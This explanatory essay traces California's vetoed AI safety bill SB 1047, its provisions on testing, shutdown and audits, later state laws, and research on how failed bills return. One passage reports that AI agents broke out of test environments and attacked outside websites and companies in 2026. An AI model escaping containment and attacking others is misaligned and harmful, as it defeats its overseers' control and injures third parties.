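# What California's vetoed AI safety bill SB 1047 left to later laws

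## How a state bill fails and how it can return

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California published a plan for regulating the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Under the plan, the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and developers would have to accept independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). He had vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. That bill, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers to test such models for their capacity to cause mass harm, be able to halt them, and submit to outside audits.

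After the veto, California, New York and Illinois passed narrower laws. By the autumn of 2026, Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His plan has no legal force until the Legislature acts on it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Still, this sequence suggests that SB 1047 won support for its ideas despite the veto. Whether it did depends on how much of the bill came back, in what form, and whether those parts would have come back anyway.

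### Frontier models and the compute threshold

All these measures concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The later state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number in a training run is the model's training compute.

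Engineers can estimate that total before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number set during training) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By that rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Engineers can also estimate the total from the hardware. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 145 days.

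Legislators use training compute to decide which models a law covers because a duty to assess a model's dangers has to apply before anyone has assessed them. Developers already know how much compute they use, and because compute tracks the cost of training, a high threshold excludes universities and most small companies. The California, New York and Illinois laws also consider revenue, placing their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

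Compute measures what went into a model and only roughly what the model can do. Better training methods get the same ability out of fewer operations. Developers have also moved towards "inference scaling", which gives a model more time to work on a problem when somebody uses it, and a count of training operations doesn't include that work. Newsom objected in 2024 that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", in the words CalMatters quoted from his veto. The expert group he set up afterwards proposed in June 2025 to judge models by several measures together, including test performance and number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, but the later laws kept the compute threshold.

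### From introduction to the governor's desk

A California bill starts as an idea that a senator or Assembly member sends to the Office of the Legislative Counsel for drafting. Opponents can then stop it at several of the steps described in the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The member introduces the bill in his or her own house, the house of origin, and ordinarily nobody may act on it for 30 days. The Rules Committee then assigns it to a policy committee for its subject, and a bill that costs money must also get through the Appropriations Committee. A committee can pass the bill with or without amendments, hold it in the suspense file, or vote it down.

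A bill that survives goes to the floor, where it needs 21 of the 40 votes in the Senate or 41 of the 80 in the Assembly. The other house then repeats the whole procedure. If that house changes the text, the house of origin must agree to the changes, and if it refuses, three members from each house try to negotiate a version that both can pass. The final text, called the enrolled bill, goes to the governor, as SB 1047 did.

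The governor can sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it and send it back with objections. Normally he has 12 days. For bills that the Legislature passes in the last days before 1 September of an even-numbered year, Article IV of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, sets a deadline of 30 September. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 one day before that deadline.

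### Why vetoes stand

In principle, the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which takes 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. In 2024 Democrats alone held 62 Assembly seats and 31 Senate seats. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses by more than two-thirds, so repeating those votes would have made them law.

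The California Legislature last overrode the veto of a whole bill in July 1979. Some accounts give 1980 instead because lawmakers restored a single budget item in February of that year (Micheli, 2024, *Data on California Veto Overrides*). The Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021) reported 8,710 vetoes over the following four decades, none of them overridden.

CalMatters asked several people why the Legislature doesn't override vetoes. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley and elsewhere, said a governor humiliated by an override will veto more of the legislators' bills in retaliation. Thad Kousser of the University of California, San Diego, said legislators are sometimes glad to let the governor kill a bill they did not want to vote against. If he is right, the margin on a bill that everyone expects the governor to veto overstates how many members want it to become law. Wiener,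 who had lost a bill on drug costs in the same month as SB 1047, thought the Legislature should override now and then but did not expect it to, calling its reluctance "a cultural dynamic in the Capitol".

The calendar makes an override harder still. Legislators have 60 days to take up a veto, not counting recesses, but every two-year session ends at midnight on 30 November of the even-numbered year. Micheli (2025), in *Considering vetoed bills in California*, concludes from these rules that after a veto in the second autumn, legislators must call themselves back to Sacramento within weeks to override it. They did not do so for SB 1047. The last entry for the bill on LegiScan's *Roll Call* page still lists the veto as awaiting consideration in the Senate, although the deadline passed in November 2024.

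A bill that stalls in the first year of a legislative session can continue into the second if it clears its first house by 31 January, but all pending bills die when the session ends. Wiener therefore could not revive SB 1047 in 2025. He needed a successor bill, SB 53, with a new number, new hearings and new votes. Starting over lets an author redraft around the governor's objections without first getting the old text amended. It also leaves no official record linking the two bills, so anyone who wants to show that SB 53 descends from SB 1047 has to rely on the texts and the people involved.

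The same rule applied to Newsom's plan. In October 2026, Senator Josh Becker announced a bill to pace AI development, but the session closed on 30 November. "There's no carryover legislation", Chris Micheli, the lobbyist cited above, said in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session*. Members could introduce bills from 7 December, and would then go into recess until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom as governor.

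Newsom would have preferred a special session, which CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) described as a way to make new laws take effect immediately. Ordinary statutes take effect the following 1 January, so one that passes in 2027 would normally not apply before 2028. An urgency bill instead takes effect when signed, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house, the same as a veto override, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

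### New York's chapter amendments

Formally, New York's governor can sign or veto a bill, as California's can, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto. In practice, the governor can also negotiate, because much of the bargaining takes place after a bill has passed.

By long-standing custom, the New York Legislature does not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it, so a bill that passes in June can wait until December. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gave the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that lawmakers passed in June 2023. The governor requested the bill on 22 December and vetoed it.

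During the wait, the governor's office can demand changes. If the sponsors and legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues a memo describing the deal, and the Legislature passes a second bill in the new year that makes the changes. This second bill, called a chapter amendment, has its own number. The agreement is informal and has no legal force, as far as the campaign group Reinvent Albany could tell in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023). A legislature could in theory let the governor sign the original bill and then not pass the amendment, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had tried this.

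The changes range from corrected dates to the removal of a bill's main provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul has made such changes more often than any predecessor, to about one bill in seven. Critics object that a few officials can privately change a bill that 213 legislators debated in public. John Kaehny of Reinvent Albany complained in New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) that some of Hochul's amendments undercut the basic purpose of the bill.

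New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, went through this process. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Hochul signed it in December 2025 after weeks of negotiating chapter amendments with lawmakers. This difference from California matters when comparing outcomes. A California governor who wants only part of a bill has to veto it and wait for another, so the public record shows a failure followed by a success. In New York, the same disagreement can end in a signature, and the cuts appear only in the text of a second bill that few people read.

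### The main bills and what became of them

| Date | Measure | State | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2024 | SB 1047 | California | The Legislature passed it in August; Newsom vetoed it on 29 September |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | California | Newsom signed it on 29 September; it took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| June–December 2025 | RAISE Act | New York | The Legislature passed it on 12 June; Hochul signed it in December, subject to a chapter amendment |
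| 2026 | SB 315 | Illinois | Became law |
| 18 September 2026 | Newsom's executive order | California | Told state agencies to recommend new safety rules by 16 November |
| 18 November 2026 | Newsom's plan for shutdown powers and independent checks | California | Recommendations only; they need legislation |
| 1 December 2026 | Draft bills by four lawmakers | California | Not yet law; Newsom promised a supporting executive order for the following week |

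### Text, coalitions and precedent

A dead bill can still leave things behind, and they do not all travel by the same route.

One way a failed bill can return is through its text, meaning both its wording and its legal concepts. SB 1047 contained a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, and the version of the bill on LegiPlex asked a state consortium for a framework to advance the "development and deployment of artificial intelligence that is safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* uses the same 13 words to describe a duty now in force. The responsible agency is also the same, and only the deadline has moved, from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027. The repeated wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. Concepts are harder to trace because drafters can reword an idea completely or attach a different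 duty to the same term. The RAISE Act as it first passed used the term "critical harm", as SB 1047 had, but the shared term alone does not show how much of the California scheme came with it.

A failed bill also leaves behind a coalition of the people and organisations that worked for it. SB 1047's supporters included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the youth group Encode Justice, the Economic Security Project California and former OpenAI employees, among others. Such a group can start the next session, or a campaign in another state, with drafts, contacts and a sense of which arguments failed, even if the next bill shares no language with the last. Opponents gain experience as well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought SB 1047, and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent academic critic of the bill, later co-led Newsom's expert group, as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible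 Harms’* noted.

Precedent here means a shift in what later counts as normal or moderate, not a court precedent. A company that fought a strict bill may come to accept a milder one, partly because the strict one showed what else was possible. OpenAI may be an example. In 2026, two years after opposing SB 1047, it published a blueprint that called for a federal framework similar to Illinois's SB 315, according to a summary in thezvi's newsletter, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. But the same blueprint asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks, so the company may have cared more about having one rule instead of fifty than about the merits of the state model. Precedent is probably the hardest of these legacies to demonstrate.

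When a provision of a failed bill reappears in a later law, that doesn't prove the bill influenced the law, because both may draw on an older source. CalMatters pointed out that SB 1047 itself tried to write into law the safety testing that large companies had already promised to the White House and to the British and South Korean governments. A later law that requires safety testing could have drawn on those promises directly and would look much the same without SB 1047.

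Events can also push legislators towards an idea that was always available. Kuang attributed Newsom's change of course in September 2026 to public alarm, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside websites and companies. A power to switch off a dangerous machine is a fairly obvious idea, and Newsom might well have arrived at it without an earlier bill. It is just as possible that the alarm moved him to act and he took the remedy from SB 1047, since officials in a hurry tend to take up proposals that someone has already drafted and debated.

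Even the CalCompute sentence, a very clear case of copying, proves only that the drafter of SB 53 had the text of SB 1047. It doesn't show whether California would have passed a frontier AI law in 2025 without SB 1047. Looking only for shared wording can also miss influence. For example, if Wiener left a provision out of SB 53 because Newsom had objected to it, SB 1047 shaped the new law through that omission.

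## What political science knows about bills that fail and come back

Political scientists have studied the return of failed proposals mostly in the US Congress, where few bills become law and an idea can come back for decades. The older research traces a few famous laws to their origins, while newer work uses computers to compare the texts of thousands of bills. None of this research looks separately at vetoed bills, which, unlike most failed bills, have already won the votes of a majority of legislators.

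### Softening up and the policy window

The usual starting point is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon describes a community of specialists (researchers, congressional staff, budget officials, academics and interest-group analysts) who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, sometimes for years. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he calls this "softening up" and says that "proposals are drafted, then amended in response to reaction and floated again". A bill that dies in committee is an ordinary part of this process.

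Kingdon compares the development of policy ideas to natural selection. New combinations of old ideas are more common than wholly new ones. To last, an idea must be technically workable, fit the values of policy specialists, have a tolerable cost, and have some chance of being accepted by politicians and the public. A bill can therefore fail even though several of its parts meet these criteria.

Softening up does not produce a law by itself. Kingdon distinguishes three streams that run largely independently: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a short period in which advocates can join the three, for example after a disaster or a change of government. Attention shifts faster than proposals can be drafted, so somebody who starts writing when the window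 opens will probably be too late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) emphasise this mismatch and add that most windows close before anyone can use them. Signé (2026) points out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that even a serious problem may get no window, because governments have limited attention and resources.

Kingdon borrowed part of this picture from the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen, who in 1972 described organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". People have favourite remedies and attach them to whatever problem comes up. A provision of SB 1047 can therefore return in response to a different danger from the one its drafters wrote it for. Advocates could offer a shutdown power as the answer either to the mass harms that Wiener had in mind or to the escaped AI agents that alarmed the public in 2026.

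### Incubated and acute innovations

How long softening up takes varies enormously. Polsby (1985), in *Political Innovation in America*, a book that first came out in 1984, traced eight American initiatives, among them the Peace Corps, the Truman Doctrine, the Council of Economic Advisers and Medicare. He compared them along seven dimensions, which Galston and McElvein (2015), in *Institutional innovation*, set out:

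- how quickly the change came
- whether experts or politicians shaped it
- how far people agreed at the outset that they had to act
- how visible the alternatives were to the public
- how sharply the parties disagreed
- how much research came first
- whether the alternatives existed before the search for a solution began

The cases tended towards one of two types. Acute innovations happen quickly, with people close to the decision working out the options as they go and relatively little conflict between the parties. One example is the Truman Doctrine of 1947, under which the United States undertook to support countries threatened by Soviet expansion. Incubated innovations take years, because people across universities, interest groups and government prepare plans long before officials are ready to decide. The plans enter politics through speeches, party platforms and hearings. By then they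 are public, and the parties tend to take sides.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, is Polsby's classic case of policy incubation. In 1945 President Truman asked Congress for health insurance for the whole population, and Congress refused. To keep the proposal alive, his officials cut it down to hospital insurance for elderly people on Social Security, and members of Congress introduced versions of it during the 1950s. The Senate voted one down in 1962 even though President Kennedy supported it. The Democrats won very large majorities in the 1964 election, and the following summer Congress had the votes to pass Medicare and include doctors' services, which the hospital bills had left out. The law still covered far fewer people than Truman had wanted twenty years earlier.

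*Modernization of the U.S. Senate* (Polsby 1988) argues that failed bills helped build support for their proposals. Hearings brought scattered interest groups together to testify. Supporters had a reason to keep their evidence on benefits and feasibility up to date, and uncommitted senators got used to the idea. Polsby's main example is Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, who introduced many bills in the late 1940s and early 1950s on civil rights, Medicare, housing, food stamps, disarmament and other subjects. The bills died in the Senate, but "a little over a decade later, most of them were law", Polsby writes. He doesn't count the bills or say how closely the later laws followed them.

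A law can also combine both patterns, with a long-prepared idea passing in a rush. Galston and McElvein explain that in a crisis, officials have to use an existing plan or accept whatever comes out of emergency meetings. In their account, federal deposit insurance involved some of each. Roughly 5,000 American banks suspended operations between the crash of 1929 and early 1933, and in March 1933 every state temporarily halted banking. Some states had already tried insuring deposits, with mixed results, but until then a federal scheme had lacked the urgency to pass. Opponents cited the failures of the state schemes, but Congress still created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation that year, which insured up to $2,500 per depositor.

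Legislators in 1933 at least had results to learn from. A vetoed bill never takes effect, so nobody finds out whether its audits would have caught anything or its shutdown rule would have driven developers away. Legislators can learn only political lessons from it, such as which companies will fight which clause and what the governor objects to. Those lessons help a sponsor write a bill that can pass, but they don't help anyone judge whether the bill would make people safer.

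### Failed bills inside successful laws

These histories rely on a scholar's judgement that an old bill and a new law contain the same idea. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, looked for a more systematic test. They defined a policy idea narrowly, as a provision that gives legal authority by setting out what a government, business or citizen can or cannot do. They used software to find long passages of nearly matching text in different bills. Their data covered 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills from the Congress of 2009–10.

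Their main case was the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform of 2010. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of bills introduced earlier in the same Congress. The matching sections came from 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. The four bills with the most matches were committee versions of the health reform itself, so some of the overlap is unsurprising. But 124 sections matched bills published before the first of those versions.

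One such section requires employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk. It matches a pair of identical bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney, who had worked on the subject for several Congresses. The act's rules on nursing homes match a bill by Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had been interested in the subject since the late 1990s. Democrats kept his language in the final act even though he opposed it. In all, Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. A provision can therefore become law after losing the coalition that first backed it, even if its own sponsor votes against it.

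Wilkerson and colleagues also ran the comparison for the whole Congress, leaving out appropriations and routine categories such as tariff suspensions and commemorative coins. They found 2,474 shared ideas linking 779 introduced bills to 136 laws. Those 779 bills were about 7% of all bills introduced in those two years, so most bills left no detectable trace in other bills that became law during that Congress. The percentage is rough because the total still includes the excluded categories.

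When the researchers tested the method against passages they had coded by hand, only 65% of the matches that the software classed as shared ideas were real. Most of the false matches were stock legal phrases, and the team improved its filter before producing the results above. The authors also say that "text reuse methods cannot establish causality". Most laws circulate as bills for months or years, so a similar bill may have copied an early draft of the eventual law rather than influenced it.

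For SB 1047, the study's bigger limitation is its time span. It compared bills within one Congress, so many of the "failed" bills were still pending when their language moved into the health act. That comparison could not have shown the earlier history of the act's best-known provision, the requirement to buy health insurance. As Wilkerson and colleagues recount, Republicans put that requirement into bills in 1993 as an alternative to President Clinton's health plan, Massachusetts adopted it in 2006, and Democrats then took it up nationally. That history is closer to what SB 1047's supporters might claim for their bill, but the evidence for it is still a narrative.

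### Counting the hitchhikers

Political scientists call a bill that becomes law as part of another bill a hitchhiker. The usual scorecards count it as a failure for its sponsor and credit whoever introduced the larger bill. This can produce absurd results, such as listing Congressman Charles Rangel as the sponsor of the Affordable Care Act because it passed under the number of his short bill on mortgage help for service members, though he had little part in its passage through the Senate.

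In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) counted hitchhikers, bills that become law as part of other bills, as successes. They found that more Senate bills become law as part of House laws than by passing on their own. Hitchhikers account for about half of all enactments, according to their summary in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, using 30 years of data, also reports that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

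Counting hitchhikers roughly doubles the apparent success rate. The Congress of 2009–10 produced 383 laws from 11,081 bills, a rate of about 3.5%. If hitchhikers made up half of all enactments in those years too, the true rate was about 7%, and more than nine bills in ten still failed.

Casas and colleagues counted only whole bills that became law as part of another bill in the same Congress. Their figures leave out bills that return in part or in a later session, so they probably understate how much of the content of failed bills eventually becomes law. California also gives bills less room than Congress does to pass inside other bills, because the state constitution limits each statute to one subject, so Wiener could not have added SB 1047 to a law on highways.

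Visibility may matter more than procedure. A LegBranch article suggests that legislators probably judge a hitchhiking provision more on its merits and less on its partisan implications because few people are watching it. If this also holds in state legislatures, the parts of a controversial bill that attract the least attention should be the most likely to pass later. CalCompute, the public computing cluster whose wording came back almost unchanged, looks like such a provision. It imposed no requirements on the companies that fought the rest of SB 1047.

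### How often sponsors try again

A sponsor who cannot attach a failed bill to a larger one can reintroduce it. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House*, a 2025 preprint, identified reintroduced House bills from 2003 to 2023 by comparing their texts. Members were more likely to reintroduce a bill if it had attracted many cosponsors, particularly ones who signed on early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also made reintroduction more likely. The paper interprets cosponsorship and attention as information about a bill's value, which the member uses to decide whether another attempt is worth the effort.

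SB 1047 does well by these standards. It had passed both houses and drawn far more attention than most state bills, so Wiener's return to the subject is not very surprising. Most members eventually give up on an idea that goes nowhere, and a decision to try again shows only that the sponsor still thinks the idea is worth pursuing.

The best check on stories like Medicare's is *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* (Burstein, Froese and Bauldry, 2005). It tracks support for a stratified random sample of 60 proposals that Congress considered in 1989–90, including obscure ones, from each proposal's first introduction until it passed or disappeared. It counts identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, even when members introduced them in different Congresses. Proposals were generally on the agenda for only a short time, so decades of reintroduction are unusual.

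Estimates of how often bills return depend heavily on what counts as the same bill. Burstein and colleagues counted a thorough rewrite as a new proposal. By that rule, SB 1047 was a proposal that disappeared after one session, and SB 53 was a separate one that passed on its first attempt. A looser rule would treat them as a single proposal that passed on its second attempt. Neither description is wrong, but the choice between them partly determines how influential SB 1047 appears.

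### Copying between states

States also copy from one another, and researchers have used shared text to study this too. *Text as Policy*, by Linder, Desmarais, Burgess and Giraudy, applied a text-matching algorithm to bills from US state legislatures and checked the results in three ways against what was already known about the bills. The aim was to measure how similar two states' proposals are without having experts read every pair, which would be too expensive across 50 legislatures.

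States that share wording may not have copied each other, though. In LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, two researchers argue that state legislators, who are short of time and know more about politics than policy, get much of their legal language from interest groups. They collected every law on two subjects, limits on insurance cover for abortion and the right to use force in self-defence. A national organisation had promoted a model bill on each. Americans United for Life spread the abortion restrictions, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model laws, spread the self-defence rules after Florida adopted them.

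The Florida case suggests how a California bill might reach the New York or Illinois legislature. A group such as Encode Justice could offer an edited draft to a sympathetic legislator there, who might never read the original. But national movements had wanted the same abortion and self-defence laws in every state for years. AI safety had fewer organised groups and a much shorter history in 2024, so the comparison may overstate how ready those groups were to spread a bill between states.

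### The failures that nobody studies

All eight of Polsby's cases are initiatives that governments eventually adopted, which makes his evidence for incubation weaker than it looks. Suppose that advocates promote 1,000 proposals for ten years each and 20 become law. A scholar who studies only those 20 will find a decade of failed bills behind each and may conclude that persistence works, even though 98% of equally persistent proposals failed. Burstein and colleagues make a similar complaint about their field, that most research covers successes, the last stages of lawmaking and controversial subjects. Kirkus Reviews made a related objection to Polsby's book, that his generalisations "seldom succeed in going beyond the cases presented".

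Legislators introduce some bills without meaning them to pass. They do it to please supporters, get into the news or embarrass an opponent, and can do it again every session with little effort. Polsby called the modern Senate a theatre in which members stage dramas to advance their careers as well as to influence policy. He argued that the publicity can make a later law easier to pass whatever the sponsor's motive, which is plausible but hard to test. SB 1047 went well beyond this kind of position-taking, since its supporters spent a session getting it through both houses.

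The theory of policy windows can fit any outcome when it is applied after the fact. A researcher can say that a window was open if a law passed, or that it closed too soon if none did. To learn something from the theory, the researcher has to say in advance what sort of event should bring back what sort of provision.

### What to expect of a vetoed bill

This research suggests that a vetoed bill will return in pieces. The uncontroversial parts are likely to come back first, with the least rewriting. The provisions that provoked the veto are likely to come back weaker, because the sponsor now knows what the governor will not sign and can bargain over it. The most contested powers may be dropped for a while, but they can return later. After an election improved Medicare's chances, Congress restored some of the scope that its supporters had given up.

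A vetoed bill should also return faster than Humphrey's bills, which had to wait more than a decade for a different Congress. A bill that has passed both houses has already gone through drafting, hearings and votes, and needs only the governor to change his mind or leave office. It would not be surprising if a narrower version returned within a session or two. No such estimate is possible for the contested parts, which could wait for years and then advance within weeks of a crisis.

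An event is most likely to revive a failed bill if it makes a harm visible to people who had not worried about it, and if advocates can plausibly connect that harm to the remedy they already have. The harm can differ from the one in the original bill. A new governor or a decisive election could also revive a bill without any accident. More research reports alone probably would not, since elected officials rarely act on a danger that still seems years away.

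If officials took the remedy from the old bill, the new one should resemble it in details such as who holds the power and what triggers it, whereas a remedy improvised under pressure will match only in its general aim. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to halt their own models, while Newsom's plan of November 2026 would let the state order a shutdown. The plan could still draw on SB 1047, since Kingdon would expect old ideas to come back recombined. But the phrase "kill switch" is poor evidence that it does, because the phrase fits both provisions despite this difference.

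## SB 1047 from introduction to the governor's desk in 2024

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before it reached the governor. Several well-known complaints about the bill concern passages that legislators had removed by August. Newsom vetoed the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), last amended on 22 August.

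Suppose that version had become law and a company planned in 2026 to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would take about 83 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $150 million.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The example passes both tests, but at a rental price below $1.20 the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not apply, whatever the model could do. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the compute threshold by regulation, but not the cost threshold, which moved only with inflation. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June analysis by staff of the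 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, accepted that the Legislature might have to revise the cost threshold if dangerous models became cheap to train.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, legislators apparently meant the original developer to remain responsible for the modified copy, which the bill called a covered model derivative. But the definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, then, a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less is neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

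The main duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime for a person
- other grave harms of comparable severity

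The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### Before training

The company in the example didn't need the state's permission to start training, but before training it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced hackers. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control.

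The bill's shutdown duty did not require companies to build an off switch into the model itself, and it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The bill let the company decide when a shutdown would be necessary, as long as it described those conditions in writing. Before shutting a model down, the company had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure.

The company had to include those conditions in its safety and security protocol, SB 1047's name for a safety framework. The protocol also had to explain how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and how the tests accounted for later modifications of the model. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and the company had to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The company had to publish the protocol and could redact it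 only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the unredacted text.

### Release and afterwards

After training, the company had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the company could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

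Tests might show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, but that its safeguards blocked nearly every attempt to get that help. The bill set no test score for deciding whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. The company would decide, and a court might later disagree. The court would judge whether the company had taken reasonable care by considering the quality of its protocol, how faithfully staff had followed it, how rigorously they had investigated the risks, and how all this compared with the practice of similar developers. Because of that comparison, carelessness across the industry could have lowered the standard for every developer.

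If the company released the model, it had 30 days to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and then had to send another each year. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor could see unredacted documents and had to report any failure to meet the bill's requirements. The company had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

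The bill would have required the company to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Companies could not prevent employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. It applied even to warnings about models too small for the rest of the bill, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies also had to provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

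### Cloud operators, penalties and the state's role

The bill also imposed duties on operators that rented out computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Running at full capacity, the smallest such cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Operators had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. They also had to be able to shut down the customer's computing resources.

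Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, except that employees could seek court orders against retaliation. A developer faced a fine if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million in the example. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol faced no fine, but a court could order it to comply. Cluster operators faced much smaller fines, starting at $50,000.

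The Government Operations Agency would have set the rules for audits and revised the compute thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The board's nine members would have included specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, along with people from industry, universities and the open-source community. It would have had no power to license models or approve individual releases.

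The bill also set up a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, the public cloud for researchers and start-ups, which would preferably be within the University of California. This part would take effect only if a later budget funded it.

### What had changed since February

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was stricter than the later versions in most respects. The table compares it with the Assembly privacy committee's amended version from June and with the final text.

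| | February | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; fine-tuned models from 3 × 10^25 operations | As in June, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | The same Division, under a five-member board | No Division; a nine-member board approves the agency's rules |
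| Perjury | Applied to a developer's finding that a model would be safe | Applied to certificates of compliance | None |
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Attorney general | Had to sue on reasonable cause; fines did not depend on harm | Could sue; fines did not depend on harm | Could sue; fines only for harm or imminent threat |
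| Outside audits | Optional | Required before release, from 2028 | Required yearly, from 2026 |

The February version of the bill required a developer to determine before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. If it could, it was exempt from most of the other duties. In the California Legislature's text of 16 April, a "limited duty exemption" had replaced this "positive safety determination". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer could not test a model without first training it. This complaint about timing was fair, but the Chamber wrongly concluded that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. A developer that could not make the determination could still train a model under the full set of duties. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so the bill then required every developer of a covered model to write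 a protocol.

The Frontier Model Division would have been a small specialist regulator that reviewed companies' certificates, accredited auditors and charged fees to fund its work. It would also have issued guidance on which AI incidents amounted to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. That role was closer to the shutdown power Newsom sought in 2026 than anything in the bill he vetoed. In August, legislators removed the Division from the bill and directed companies' reports to the attorney general, whose office would have needed to find its own technical expertise.

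The same round of amendments removed the perjury clauses. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake in a safety document would not have been a crime. Some critics had claimed that such a mistake could put a developer in jail, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted a version of this claim, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. Still, an executive asked to sign a prediction about an untested technology might reasonably have worried about having to prove good faith to a prosecutor.

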